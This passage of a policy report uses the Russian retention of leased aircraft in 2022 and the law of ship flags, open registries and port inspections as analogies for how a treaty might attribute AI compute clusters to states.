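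AerCap could not always hold its aircraft, even when they were outside Russia. It tried to stop two from leaving the Dominican Republic on 2 and 3 March, but both departed. One of them flew from Russia to Egypt on 7 March, and AerCap eventually recovered it there. AerCap also managed to hold another aircraft in Turkey.

Savelyev put the number of aircraft Russia lost in this way at 78 in March 2022 and 75 a year later. *Pourquoi la Russie refuse de rendre plus de 200 Airbus et Boeing* (Yehaiten, 2026), which draws on the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that 407 of the 515 foreign-leased aircraft stayed in Russia, which implies that 108 did not. By any of these counts, most of the fleet stayed in Russia. A few owners later got aircraft back with Russian permission. The airline S7 returned two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that it could not use because Russia had banned the type from flying,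 and even this took eight months.

A data center never leaves its host state, so an owner whose chips are in a hostile state would have no equivalent of the flight to Mexico City.

### What ICAO and other countries did

ICAO began by sharing information. Its Council discussed the re-registrations on 7 March. On 18 March it posted details of aircraft with suspended certificates on a secure website and wrote to all its members, reminding them to check foreign operators. Ireland went further and asked other states to keep the aircraft out of their airspace unless they had consulted the Irish regulator.

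Some states acted against the aircraft. Savelyev complained that Turkey, Azerbaijan and Armenia, which he called friendly, had detained aircraft or hampered Russia. Other states let the aircraft operate. In June 2022, 19 members of the ICAO Council submitted examples of Russian airlines flying abroad after Bermuda had suspended the aircraft's certificates, some of them individually as early as 2 March. Five of these flights took place after ICAO's letter of 18 March, three to Tajikistan, one to Kyrgyzstan and one from Sri Lanka. The first was on 25 March, three days after Savelyev told senators that Russia now flew abroad only with aircraft that had been Russian from the start.

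The list came from states that were accusing Russia, and they described it as a few examples. It shows that some countries accepted the flights, but not how many refused them. The convention did not require any of these countries to accept the aircraft. Bermuda had suspended its certificates, and Russia's second registration of the aircraft was not valid, so Russia's certificates did not come from the state of registry. ICAO had no inspectors of its own to make countries refuse the flights.

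The formal procedure took longer. On 28 March ICAO asked Russia how it made sure that aircraft had left their old registers. Russia provided no evidence that it did so, and on 15 June ICAO issued a significant safety concern, a public warning about a state's oversight. On 22 June the Council decided by majority that Russia had infringed Ukraine's sovereignty over its airspace (Article 1) and the rules on registration and the documents an aircraft must carry (Articles 18, 19, 29 and 31). It referred the matter to the Assembly with a draft resolution condemning Russia. ICAO (2023) later circulated the condemnation to its members in a bulletin.

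None of this returned an aircraft, and the registry states did not take the dispute much further. In June 2022, an Irish minister said that his department had written to ICAO but that Ireland had no plans for international legal action (Oireachtas, 2022).

### What the courts decided about control

The owners turned to their insurers, and the dispute raised the question of who had kept the aircraft. The insurers covering ordinary risks would have to pay if the Russian airlines had made a commercial decision not to return them, and the war-risks insurers would have to pay if the Russian government had kept them. The case before the English High Court concerned 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for over $4.5 billion.

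The evidence was mixed on whether the airlines or the government was responsible for keeping the aircraft in Russia. Before 10 March the aviation agency had mostly issued recommendations, and in a leaked letter the transport ministry's lawyers reportedly said that the agency's telegrams had no legal force. The airlines also had an obvious interest in keeping aircraft they needed. However, Tatiana Fileva, a shareholder and former chief executive of S7, said in 2023 that the airline did not control which aircraft stayed and which left. The leasing companies disagreed too. AerCap preferred to blame the airlines, partly because its war cover was limited to $1.2 billion, while the others blamed the government.

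Butcher decided in June 2025 that the Russian government had caused the loss. According to the court's summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), the owners lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when the export ban took effect, and could recover from their war-risks insurers. That was two days before Bermuda suspended the certificates and almost two weeks before Resolution 411 took effect. On the court's view, the owners lost the aircraft before Russia created its second registration, and the loss came from Russia's power over its own territory.

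The judgment settles an insurance question between private companies and doesn't bind Russia, which denies taking anything. Savelyev said in June 2022 that Russia had expropriated nothing and that airlines were still paying rent in roubles into special accounts. Three months earlier he had told a parliamentary committee that the West would not service the aircraft because Russia had taken someone else's property.

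The Court of Appeal has also allowed the war-risks insurers to challenge the ruling on four grounds, though the five-day hearing had not been scheduled as of April 2026 (Oddy, 2026, *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims*). Oddy's law firm represents AerCap. The insurers dispute what the policies cover, whether the aircraft were lost, and whether AerCap must give credit for certain sums under its later settlements. They do not argue on any of the four grounds that the airlines, rather than the government, kept the aircraft.

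A second English trial, scheduled for autumn 2026, concerns the insurance that the airlines arranged. Earlier in that litigation, another High Court judge refused to leave the claims to Russian courts because the owners were very unlikely to get a fair trial there. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* reports that the reinsurers will argue that Russian law bars the owners from claiming directly. The Irish High Court heard similar claims in 2024, according to Hausfeld's *Aviation disputes legal update on the Russian aircraft lessor policy claims*.

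Many owners have settled instead. In 2023 AerCap received about $1.3 billion through settlements with Russian airlines and a Russian insurer. Yehaiten reports that these and other deals had resolved the disputes over 204 aircraft by 2025, which leaves just over 200 unresolved. Russia's special registration rules were due to expire at the end of 2026, but the transport ministry is considering an extension to the end of 2028.

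### How unusual was the Russian case?

Most transfers under Article 83 bis probably end without a dispute, but the evidence is indirect. ICAO's count of registered agreements doesn't show how they worked or ended, and the defects its audits found are a separate problem from disputes between governments over an aircraft.

The lack of other well-known disputes is weak evidence that the arrangement held. In 1999 the ICAO Council agreed that it might report infractions of the convention only where important considerations were at stake. A dispute over a few aircraft could easily stay between two regulators and never reach the Council.

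The agreement between Bermuda and Russia is one of the better examples of ordinary cooperation. It lasted for 23 years and stayed in place when the EU imposed sanctions over Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which did not yet ban the supply of civil aircraft. The 2022 sanctions banned it and also cut off the data, parts and inspections that the division of duties depended on.

Counting failed agreements also understates the damage. The Russian case involved only a few of the more than 400 agreements that ICAO had registered, but Bermuda's agreement with Russia alone covered over 700 aircraft.

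## How does a ship get a nationality, and what does the flag state owe?

A ship in mid-ocean is on no state's territory, unlike the leased aircraft inside Russia, which the Russian government could reach whichever register they were on. The law of the sea therefore uses nationality to determine who has authority over a ship. The basic rules are in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982 and in force since 1994. They put each ship under the authority of one state, called the flag state, whose nationality it holds.

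Article 91 lets every state set its own conditions for registering ships and granting them its nationality. A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly, and that state must issue documents to prove it. The article also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but does not define the term.

States use this freedom differently. A closed registry accepts only ships whose owners or crew have ties to the country, while an open registry accepts ships whose owners have little or no connection to it. Open registries differ widely in how well they supervise their ships. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, explains that no binding international framework regulates the registration process itself.

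Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship sails under only one flag and cannot change it during a voyage or in a port of call unless its ownership really changes or it moves to another register. A ship that uses two flags for convenience can claim neither nationality, and other states may treat it as stateless. The Chicago Convention makes an aircraft's second registration invalid but has no comparable penalty.

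On the high seas the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction, with a few exceptions such as piracy. *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, a speech (Heidar, 2026) by the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), uses the case of the Panamanian tanker *Norstar* to show how far this reaches. The ship had sold fuel to yachts on the high seas. Italy regarded the sales as part of a tax fraud, and Spain arrested the ship in port at Italy's request. The tribunal, which the 1982 convention created, held that a state violates the freedom of navigation if it applies its criminal and customs laws to foreign ships' lawful activities on the high seas, even if it makes the arrest in port.

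Unlike ships on the high seas, data centers always stand on some state's territory, so a "flag" for chips could not give the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over them.

### The duties that come with the flag

Article 94 requires every state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. In practice, the flag state has to:

- keep a register of its ships, apart from very small ones, and apply its law to each ship and its master, officers and crew;
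- have a qualified surveyor inspect each ship before registration and at suitable intervals afterwards, and see that it carries the charts and instruments it needs;
- make sure that the master and officers are qualified, that the crew is large and skilled enough for the ship, and that they know the rules on safety, collisions, pollution and radio;
- hold an inquiry into any high-seas accident involving one of its ships that kills or seriously injures another state's nationals, or seriously damages another state's ships or installations or the marine environment;
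- investigate when another state reports that it is not controlling a ship properly, and correct the problem if necessary.

The flag state must follow generally accepted international safety regulations, which mostly come from the IMO, rather than choose its own standards. Its duties can therefore develop without amendments to the 1982 convention.

These duties have limits. In 2015, a group of West African states asked ITLOS what a flag state owes if its ships fish illegally in another country's waters. The tribunal answered that the flag state has a duty of due diligence. It must prohibit such fishing, monitor and enforce the ban, and investigate reports of violations, but it does not have to guarantee that no ship breaks the rules. As Heidar explains, international law does not treat a private ship's conduct as the flag state's own, so the state is responsible only if it fails in its own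 duties.

A compute treaty could likewise make a state responsible for overseeing a cluster without treating every training run on it as an act of that state.

### What the "genuine link" came to mean

The requirement grew out of a long argument over foreign-owned ships. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, traces the argument to the 1890s, when the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, proposed that only a state's own nationals should own and control the ships under its flag. Governments did not adopt the proposal. After the Second World War, Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted foreign shipowners with lower taxes and lighter regulation. Trade unions in particular objected that these states could not control conditions on the ships.

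In 1956 the draft articles of the UN's International Law Commission, which drafts treaties, required a genuine link between a ship and its flag state for other states to recognise the ship's nationality. One common proposal for defining the link was that residents of the flag state should hold a majority of the ship, but national practice varied so much that the commission left "genuine link" undefined. Governments removed the recognition condition when they adopted the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, and the 1982 convention followed the 1958 text.

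ITLOS had to interpret the requirement of a genuine link between a ship and its flag state in a case about the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Its owner was Cypriot, its manager Scottish, its charterer Swiss and its crew mostly Ukrainian. In October 1997 Guinea arrested the ship for supplying fuel to fishing boats off the Guinean coast, prosecuted the master and confiscated the cargo. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea argued that Saint Vincent had no authority over the ship's owner or operator, so there was no genuine link and Guinea did not have to recognise the ship's nationality or answer the claim.

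ITLOS's *Navire « SAIGA » (No. 2)* (1999) rejected the argument that a state may refuse to recognize a ship's flag if the ship lacks a genuine link to the flag state. The judges relied mainly on two grounds. The first was the removal of the recognition clause in 1958. The second was the remedy in Article 94, which lets a state that suspects poor control report it to the flag state but does not let it disregard the flag. The tribunal concluded that the link requirement exists to make flag states perform their duties better, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration.

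Guinea had also failed to prove that the link was missing. Saint Vincent had pointed to a local company that represented the owner, yearly inspections by private surveyors whom Saint Vincent had engaged, and a legal preference for Vincentian crew. Guinea had further weakened its position by not questioning the ship's nationality until October 1998, a year after the arrest. Its own summons had named Saint Vincent as liable under civil law, and its court of appeal had described Saint Vincent as the flag state.

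The tribunal also treated the ship, its cargo and everyone involved in running it as a single unit linked to the flag state, so Saint Vincent could claim for the losses of people and companies from several other countries. If a compute treaty took this approach, the state to which it attributed a cluster would represent the owner, the provider and the customers, whatever their nationalities. That would be simple to administer, but it would hide the differences between them that a count by customer is meant to show.

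In 2014 the tribunal confirmed its reading in the case of the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian tanker arrested by Guinea-Bissau. It held that the genuine link requires a flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over a ship once it is registered, and is not a condition for granting nationality.

Critics argue that these rulings indirectly support registries that do little to control their ships. Heidar replies that both cases concerned the narrower question of whether one state may decide for itself to disregard another's registration. The tribunal has not ruled on the consequences when a flag state is unable or unwilling to control a ship it has registered.

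Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes that when a state knowingly shelters ships engaged in illegal trade, such as tankers evading oil sanctions, other states should be allowed to refuse to recognise its flag. The registration would remain valid, but the flag state could not rely on its exclusive jurisdiction against those states. He thinks the *Saiga* judgment confused the validity of registration with recognition of the flag. However, the judges held that Guinea could not refuse to recognise the *Saiga*'s right to fly its flag, which seems to rule out refusing recognition as well as challenging registration. He also accepts that identifying an unwilling flag state may be difficult. Each government would have to judge the motives of another, often one it was already in dispute with.

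### The failed attempt to define the link

The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) tried to settle the matter by treaty. Sturmey's *The United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships* dates the effort to a 1974 resolution of UNCTAD's shipping committee on the economic effects of having or lacking a genuine link. Negotiations began in 1984, and governments adopted UNCTAD's *United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships* in 1986.

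The convention lets each state choose between requiring its nationals to take part in owning its ships, at a level sufficient for effective control, and requiring that a "satisfactory part" of the crew be its nationals or residents. The text sets no percentage for either. A state that chooses the crew test can apply it across a whole company or fleet instead of ship by ship, and can take into account how many qualified seafarers it has.

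The shipowning company, or a subsidiary, should also be established in the flag state or have its principal place of business there. If not, a local representative who can accept legal claims and meet the owner's responsibilities is enough. Saint Vincent had a similar arrangement for the owner of the *Saiga*. Had the convention entered into force, it would probably have excluded few registries.

The UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships is not in force. It needs 40 parties with at least 25% of world tonnage, measured by a table of merchant fleets as of July 1985. The United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies sur les conditions d'immatriculation des navires*, a French-language record of the treaty's status, lists 15 parties. Their entries in the 1985 table add up to about 17% of world tonnage, including 15 points from Liberia, one of the largest open registries. If Panama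 joined, the convention would meet the tonnage condition but still be 24 states short.

The convention also has stricter identification rules, which require a flag state to ensure that people with a legitimate interest can easily find out who owns and operates a ship. IMO has achieved part of this through the main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). As Heidar notes, an amendment to SOLAS introduced a mandatory record of changes in a ship's flag, owner, manager and inspecting company. A similar record kept with a compute cluster would show each change of provider or customer, but it would help with cases such as the Chinese developer in Malaysia only if it named the people behind the local company.

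### Private surveyors and public responsibility

Few flag states have enough surveyors to inspect ships worldwide. Most rely at least partly on classification societies, private organisations such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, which set technical standards and check whether ships meet them. Owners already use these societies because insurers and customers expect it. A flag state can also authorise a society to carry out official surveys and issue safety certificates in its name, which makes the society a "recognized organization".

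The flag state and the society put this arrangement into a written agreement. IMO's *Model Agreement for the Authorization of Recognized Organizations* (2022) provides a template based on its codes for flag states and for the societies. The state remains responsible for the work it delegates, and under SOLAS it must fully guarantee that the surveys are complete and efficient. ICAO used "delegation" in the same sense before Article 83 bis, except that the delegate was another government rather than a private body.

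Delegation helps small states run large registries. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a few offices in major ports, reputable classification societies, cooperation with other states and the power to remove bad ships can be enough to control a fleet. He cites Liberia and the Marshall Islands as respected registries with limited domestic resources. His argument weakens the old assumption that control requires a large navy or many consulates.

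The shipowner usually chooses and pays the society, so the society may be reluctant to fail a ship and lose a customer. The flag state needs enough expertise to check the society's work and must be willing to withdraw its authorization. A host state without specialists in AI hardware would face the same problem if it hired private auditors to inspect data centers.

### How IMO audits flag states

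IMO audits its member states to check whether they are meeting their obligations. TRACECA's *Voluntary IMO Member State Audit Scheme (VIMSAS)*, training material from a transport programme for Europe, the Caucasus and Asia, dates the audit scheme to a resolution of November 2003. The scheme resembled ICAO's audits and was voluntary, but the resolution left open the possibility of making it compulsory. IMO's Assembly adopted a new framework in 2013, and audits became mandatory in 2016.

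The auditors assess the government, not individual ships. They look at whether the state has put IMO's treaties into national law, whether it has enough trained staff, how it supervises its classification societies and whether it investigates accidents. They audit against the IMO Instruments Implementation Code, which covers a state's duties towards its own ships, along its coast and in its ports. IMO's *2025 Non-exhaustive List of Obligations* (2025) helps identify the treaty duties that auditors can examine. IMO's *Member State Manual to Assist in the Preparation for the Audit* (2022), a draft guide for governments, focuses on unclear points and areas that caused difficulty in earlier audits.

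After the audit, the state is expected to correct the problems, and IMO offers technical help. The scheme suits governments that want to improve but lack the means. It has less effect on a government that profits from neglect, because IMO cannot fine a state or close its register. Foreign ports also inspect individual ships, which provides a separate check.

### Renting a ship under another flag

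A bareboat charter is the shipping version of a dry lease. The charterer rents the ship without a crew, takes complete possession for an agreed period and appoints the master and crew. Some states let the ship fly the flag of the charterer's state during that time, which is called bareboat charter registration. The 1986 convention describes the procedure, but because it is not in force, the details depend on national laws such as Britain's Merchant Shipping Act 1995.

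Suppose a British company charters a ship on Liberia's register for five years and wants to register it in Britain. The ship has a bank mortgage. The company must be eligible to own a British ship, because the act applies the ownership conditions to the charterer instead of the owner. Under the 1986 convention's procedure, the British registry would also need details of any registered mortgages and evidence that Liberia had suspended the ship's right to fly its flag. The ship would then be on both registers but fly only the British flag.

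Britain then registers the ship for the length of the charter. The ship flies the British flag and British shipping law applies to it, so Britain takes over the surveys, crewing rules and accident inquiries. The UNCTAD text likewise requires the new flag state to have full jurisdiction and control. It treats the charterer as the owner for registration, but gives the charterer no ownership rights beyond those in the charter contract.

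The British act, however, leaves ownership and mortgages to the law of the country of original registration, in this case Liberia. The bank therefore does not need a new mortgage in Britain, and the charterer cannot use the British registration to sell or mortgage the ship as its own.

When the charter period ends, the British registration ends automatically. The 1986 convention would also have the charterer's state notify the first registry once the charterer's state has deleted the ship, so that the original flag can be restored.

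| Question | Before the charter | During the charter | After the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose flag does the ship fly? | Liberia's | Britain's | Liberia's |
| Who oversees safety and crew? | Liberia | Britain | Liberia |
| Whose law governs ownership and mortgages? | Liberia's | Liberia's | Liberia's |

The treatment of mortgages took longer to settle internationally. In United Nations talks on a ship mortgage treaty, some delegations saw no need to cover bareboat registration, while others wanted clearer rules because the practice was spreading. Marine Link's *A Call For Clarification In Bareboat Chartering Law* reports that Clay Maitland, an executive at a ship registry company, urged UNCTAD to amend the 1986 convention for the same reason. Lapa et al. (2017), examining whether that convention failed, discuss the conflict between dual registration and existing claims on a ship. The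 1993 mortgage treaty leaves recognition of mortgages to the law of the original register and requires the lenders' consent before the flag changes, but few states have joined it.

An aircraft keeps its nationality under an Article 83 bis agreement, but the chartered ship becomes British for five years. A treaty that counted ships by flag would therefore move it from Liberia's total to Britain's. The procedure also avoids the double registration seen in Russia in 2022, because the second state registers the ship only after the first has suspended the ship's right to fly its flag, and British law ends the second registration when the charter ends.

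In the 100,000-chip cluster example, the same approach would attribute the 40,000 chips to state C for the six months of its bare-metal rental. C would include them in its total and have to inspect them, and they would return to their original state's total when the rental ended. But a charterer can bring its ship to a port where its own state's surveyors work, while the rented chips stay in the host state.

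## What happens when shipowners can choose the flag?

A bareboat charter can put a ship on the register of the country whose company runs it. But UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) found that 70% of the world fleet's carrying capacity is registered outside its owner's country. Open registries make this possible by competing for foreign owners. A compute treaty that attributed clusters by registration could similarly let providers choose which state their clusters are attributed to.

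### What the state sells

An open registry sells a state's nationality to shipowners for a registration fee and an annual charge, usually based on the ship's size. The state typically does not tax what the ship earns abroad. The owner can hire a crew from any country, hold the ship through a company that discloses little, and borrow against it under a mortgage law that banks know. Small states can offer this cheaply because they can leave surveys to classification societies and hire a private company to run the registry. Companies based in Virginia run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

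UNCTAD measured the value of the world fleet at the start of 2025 by flag and by the owner's country.

| Country | Share of fleet value under its flag | Share of fleet value its owners hold |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 13.6% | 0.4% or less |
| Panama | 11.8% | 0.4% or less |
| Marshall Islands | 10.7% | 0.4% or less |
| China | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Greece | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Japan | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| United States | 1.0% | 7.3% |

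The three registries have even higher shares of carrying capacity. Voronoi's *The Maritime Giants* puts Liberia at 17.4%, Panama at 15.2% and the Marshall Islands at 12.5%, or 45.1% together. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) shows the same countries leading both rankings a year later, although Greece had the largest owned fleet by capacity.

Owners also move between registries. The German shipping institute ISL found that Panama lost 3.9% of its tonnage while Liberia gained 6.1% (*Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*). A registry that raises its fees or tightens its rules risks losing ships.

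Attributing ships by flag would assign Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands over a third of the fleet's value, though their own companies own almost none of it. Under a compute cap, the same rule would let states with few chips sell their unused allowance by registering foreign clusters. The companies that controlled those clusters could then use more compute than their own states' allowances permitted.

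### The dispute over open registries

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which represents transport unions worldwide, has campaigned since 1948 against what it calls flags of convenience, meaning flags flown by ships whose owners and controllers are in another country. Its list of these flags includes Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. The ITF argues that owners use them to avoid the wages, labour rules and unions of their own countries. Crew with unpaid wages may then have to pursue a company whose owners are hidden, and their only help may come from a flag state that earns fees from that company.

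Shipowners answer that the large open registries perform well. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), their trade association, grades flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and ratification of safety and labour treaties. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Malta each had at most one potential negative indicator. The ICS has an interest in the result, since its members use these flags. The inspection results are a better test than treaty ratification, because ratifying a treaty is easier than enforcing it.

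### How a port inspects a foreign ship

Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the state whose port they enter. The state can inspect a ship under any flag because the ship is on its territory. Nine regional agreements coordinate these inspections. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) covers Europe and Canada, and the Tokyo MOU covers much of the Asia-Pacific. Members of each agreement apply the same safety, pollution and labour treaties and share results, so an owner can't easily escape a bad record by using another port in the region.

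When a Liberian bulk carrier is due in Rotterdam, a shared database gives it a risk profile based on factors such as its type and age, past inspections, operating company, classification society and flag. Inspectors check high-risk ships more often. A ship can qualify as low risk only if its flag state is on the Paris MoU's White List and has provided evidence of an IMO audit.

A Dutch inspector boards the ship, checks its certificates and the crew's papers, and looks around. The treaties generally require the inspector to accept valid certificates unless there are clear grounds to think the ship or crew does not match them. If there are, the inspector examines the ship in more detail.

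The inspector records each deficiency and sets a deadline for correcting it. According to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*, inspectors detain a ship when it or its crew "does not correspond substantially with the applicable conventions". They hold it until it can sail without endangering people on board or unreasonably threatening the marine environment. The port state notifies the flag state, and an inspector checks the repairs before release. Tokyo MOU members made 12,607 follow-up inspections in 2025, 11% of them remotely.

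If the port cannot do the repairs, the ship may sail to an agreed repair yard. A ship that never arrives there, or that inspectors detain repeatedly, can be banned from every port in the Paris MoU region. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 45 such bans from 2023 to 2025, including 33 after repeated detentions and 11 after a ship failed to reach the yard.

These records also affect the market for flags. Ships under a flag with a good record face fewer inspections and delays, which gives a registry a commercial reason to turn away bad ships.

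### What the detention rates show

The 2025 reports give the number of inspections under each flag and the share that ended in detention.

| Flag | Paris MoU inspections | Detained | Tokyo MOU inspections | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 3.3% | 3,484 | 2.4% |
| Liberia | 2,221 | 4.7% | 5,067 | 2.6% |
| Panama | 1,891 | 5.4% | 9,824 | 4.5% |
| China | 114 | 2.6% | 1,152 | 0.4% |
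| Greece | 168 | 3.6% | 223 | 1.8% |
| Japan | 81 | 0.0% | 259 | 3.9% |
| Comoros | 89 | 23.6% | 90 | 15.6% |
| Tanzania | 85 | 28.2% | 147 | 16.3% |
| Cameroon | 35 | 34.3% | 88 | 17.0% |
| All flags | 16,474 | 4.2% | 35,546 | 3.5% |

The three largest open registries have detention rates close to the average. Their combined rate was 4.6% in the Paris region, against 4.0% for all other flags, and 3.6% in the Tokyo region, against 3.4%. The Marshall Islands did better than average in both regions, Panama did worse in both, and Liberia's result varied by region. Ships under the worst flags are detained at several times these rates, and some of those flags, such as the Comoros, are also open registries. How carefully a registry selects and supervises its ships therefore predicts safety better than whether it is open to foreign owners.

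All three are also on the Paris MoU's White List, but the list is easier to join than it sounds. The Paris MoU takes 7% as the tolerable detention rate and allows for chance. A flag with N inspections in three years is on the White List if its detentions stay below

N × 0.07 − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93).

Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, so its limit was 401 − 0.5 − 32, or about 369 detentions. It had 338, a rate of 5.9%. That rate was well above the regional average, but Panama still qualified comfortably because the yardstick is higher than the average.

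Detention rates are also an imperfect measure of a fleet. A flag's detention rate depends partly on its mix of ships, because inspectors pick risky ships more often and general cargo ships fail far more often than container ships. It also depends on where the ships are inspected. In 2025 China detained ships in 7.0% of its inspections and Viet Nam in 0.1%, although both apply the same agreement and high-risk ships made up similar shares of their inspections (49% and 44%). If a compute treaty relied on host states to inspect data centers, inspection results could differ in the same way unless the treaty also provided for checks on the inspectors.

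The figures cover only part of the ITF's complaint. Inspectors do check working conditions. In a three-month campaign on crew wages and employment contracts in late 2024, Paris MoU members detained 30 of 3,863 ships (0.8%) for faults in those areas. This suggests that most ships in European ports meet the international labour rules the campaign checked, but it does not show whether owners use foreign flags to pay less than their own countries' unions would accept.

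### Ships that never call at the port

Port state control depends on the ship entering a port whose government wants to inspect it. The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships pass along its members' coasts without stopping and so fall outside its inspection system. In 2025 its inspectors detained only 2.7% of the oil tankers they examined, but that rate doesn't cover the tankers that stay away.

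Inspectors also look for unsafe ships, not for breaches of sanctions. The Paris MoU suspended Russia in May 2022, but Russia remains a member of the Tokyo MOU, whose central database is in Moscow. Russian inspectors detained ships in 5.6% of their inspections at Pacific ports in 2025, above the regional average. A Russian port can therefore enforce safety rules fairly strictly and still load oil that Western governments have sanctioned.

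A data center cannot avoid inspection by staying away, as a ship can, if its host state has joined the treaty and wants to inspect it. But inspecting the chips would not reveal who was renting them, just as inspecting a ship's hull does not reveal who owns the cargo.

### False flags and tankers without nationality

The ships that avoid these ports include much of the "shadow fleet", tankers with obscure owners that carry Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil in breach of Western sanctions. FleetLeaks' *Spain Boards Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker in Arabia* (2026) reports that the EU had sanctioned nearly 700 of them by July 2026. When a registry removes a sanctioned tanker, the owner can apply to another with looser checks. If no registry will take the tanker, the owner can buy certificates from a fraudulent registry, which issues them in the name of a state that never authorised it.

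The Tokyo MOU's inspection records give a rough measure of both practices. Its members inspected no ships under Gambia's flag in 2023, three in 2024 and 53 in 2025, and they detained 17 of those 53. Inspections of ships under São Tomé and Príncipe's flag rose from 17 to 140 over the same period. Flag-hopping would produce sudden growth like this, but the figures cover all types of ship, and a registry can also attract ordinary customers.

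The Tokyo MOU considers the ships it found flying the flags of Aruba, Malawi, Eswatini and Sint Maarten to be fraudulently registered. Malawi and Eswatini are landlocked. Tokyo MOU members did not inspect any such ships in 2023, but did so 13 times in 2024 and 43 times in 2025. The organization disregards these inspections when it grades flags, because no flag state actually registered the ships.

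These 43 inspections are a minimum and do not show how many tankers were involved. They include all kinds of ships, may include the same ship more than once, and miss every ship that stayed out of port. No reliable total of stateless tankers seems to exist.

A false flag leaves a ship without nationality unless it has a genuine registration elsewhere. On the high seas, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is stateless. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not specify what the boarding state may do once it confirms that the ship is stateless, and governments have responded in different ways. On 1 December 2026, Spanish naval commandos on an EU mission boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports that the EU force confirmed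 the sanctioned tanker had no nationality and then released it.

Britain went further in June 2026, when it seized the tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel, according to FleetLeaks' *UK Royal Marines Seize Russian-Controlled Tanker in English* (2026). The ship was taking 700,000 barrels of Russian crude to Egypt under the flag of Cameroon, which has the worst record on the Paris MoU's list.

### The chase of the *Bella 1*

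The United States sanctioned the tanker *Bella 1* in 2024. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, citing the Associated Press, reports allegations that the ship had smuggled cargo for a company linked to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. In December 2025 it was heading for Venezuela, where U.S. forces were blockading sanctioned tankers. The U.S. Coast Guard tried to board it in the Caribbean, but the crew refused and turned into the Atlantic. According to Newsbeast's *Πρώτη αντίδραση από Ρωσία για την κατάληψη του τάνκερ*, the ship had been flying a false Guyanese flag, which gave the United States grounds to board.

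The ship then took a new flag and name while the Coast Guard followed it. Russia's transport ministry said the ship received a temporary permit on 24 December to fly the Russian flag, according to India TV's *Russia enraged after US seizes Moscow-flagged Venezuelan oil tanker, tensions high*. Censor.NET's *US seized tanker Bella-1, with Russian ships and submarine nearby*, which draws on Reuters, dates the first reports of a roughly painted Russian flag on the ship to 30 December. A day later the ship officially became the *Marinera*, with Sochi as its port of registry. Russia also sent a diplomatic note asking the United States to end the pursuit.

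U.S. forces boarded the tanker on 7 January 2026, in the North Atlantic between Scotland and Iceland, under a warrant from a U.S. federal court. Russian naval vessels, including a submarine, were nearby but did not stop them. The ship's Russian owner, Burevestmarin, said it was empty. Russia protested that no state may use force on the high seas against a ship properly registered in another state. La Gaceta's *Rusia denuncia como “piratería” la incautación estadounidense del petrolero Bella 1* reports that the United States did not accept the new registration and treated the ship as stateless.

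The legal dispute depends on whether a stateless ship can gain a flag's protection during a chase. The chase had lasted more than two weeks by 7 January, so it probably began before Russia issued the permit. Russia could call the entry at Sochi a change of registry, which the UN convention allows even during a voyage. The United States could reply that it had a right to board from the start, and that a ship with a false flag had no registry to change from. The *Saiga* judgment doesn't settle this, because it concerned a state that denied a genuine link long after the ship's registration. Russia also can't easily take the matter to the tribunal that decided *Saiga*, since the United States has never joined the convention.

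The *Bella 1*'s new flag did not prevent its seizure or sale. The U.S. government sold the ship to a Maryland company, which resold it to a shipbreaker in Bangladesh. Schuler reports in *Shadow Fleet Tanker Captain Pleads Guilty After Weeks-Long Atlantic Chase* (2026) that the former master of a tanker the Coast Guard had pursued across the Atlantic for weeks pleaded guilty in a U.S. federal court in June 2026. The description fits the *Bella 1*.

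Burevestmarin then asked a Bangladeshi court for the ship and $10.73 million in damages. On 5 November the court ordered the arrest of the ship, which is now under guard off the port of Chattogram, according to FleetLeaks' *US-Sanctioned Russian Oil Tanker Arrested at Chattogram Port* (2026). The ownership claim is therefore before a court in the state where the ship is now, which is neither its last flag state nor the state that seized it.

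A compute provider or customer under investigation could also change its nationality on paper, as the Chinese developer in Malaysia did when suppliers tightened their checks. A treaty could guard against this by fixing attribution on the date an inquiry opens, regardless of any later change of company or registration.

### What the IMO has done about registration

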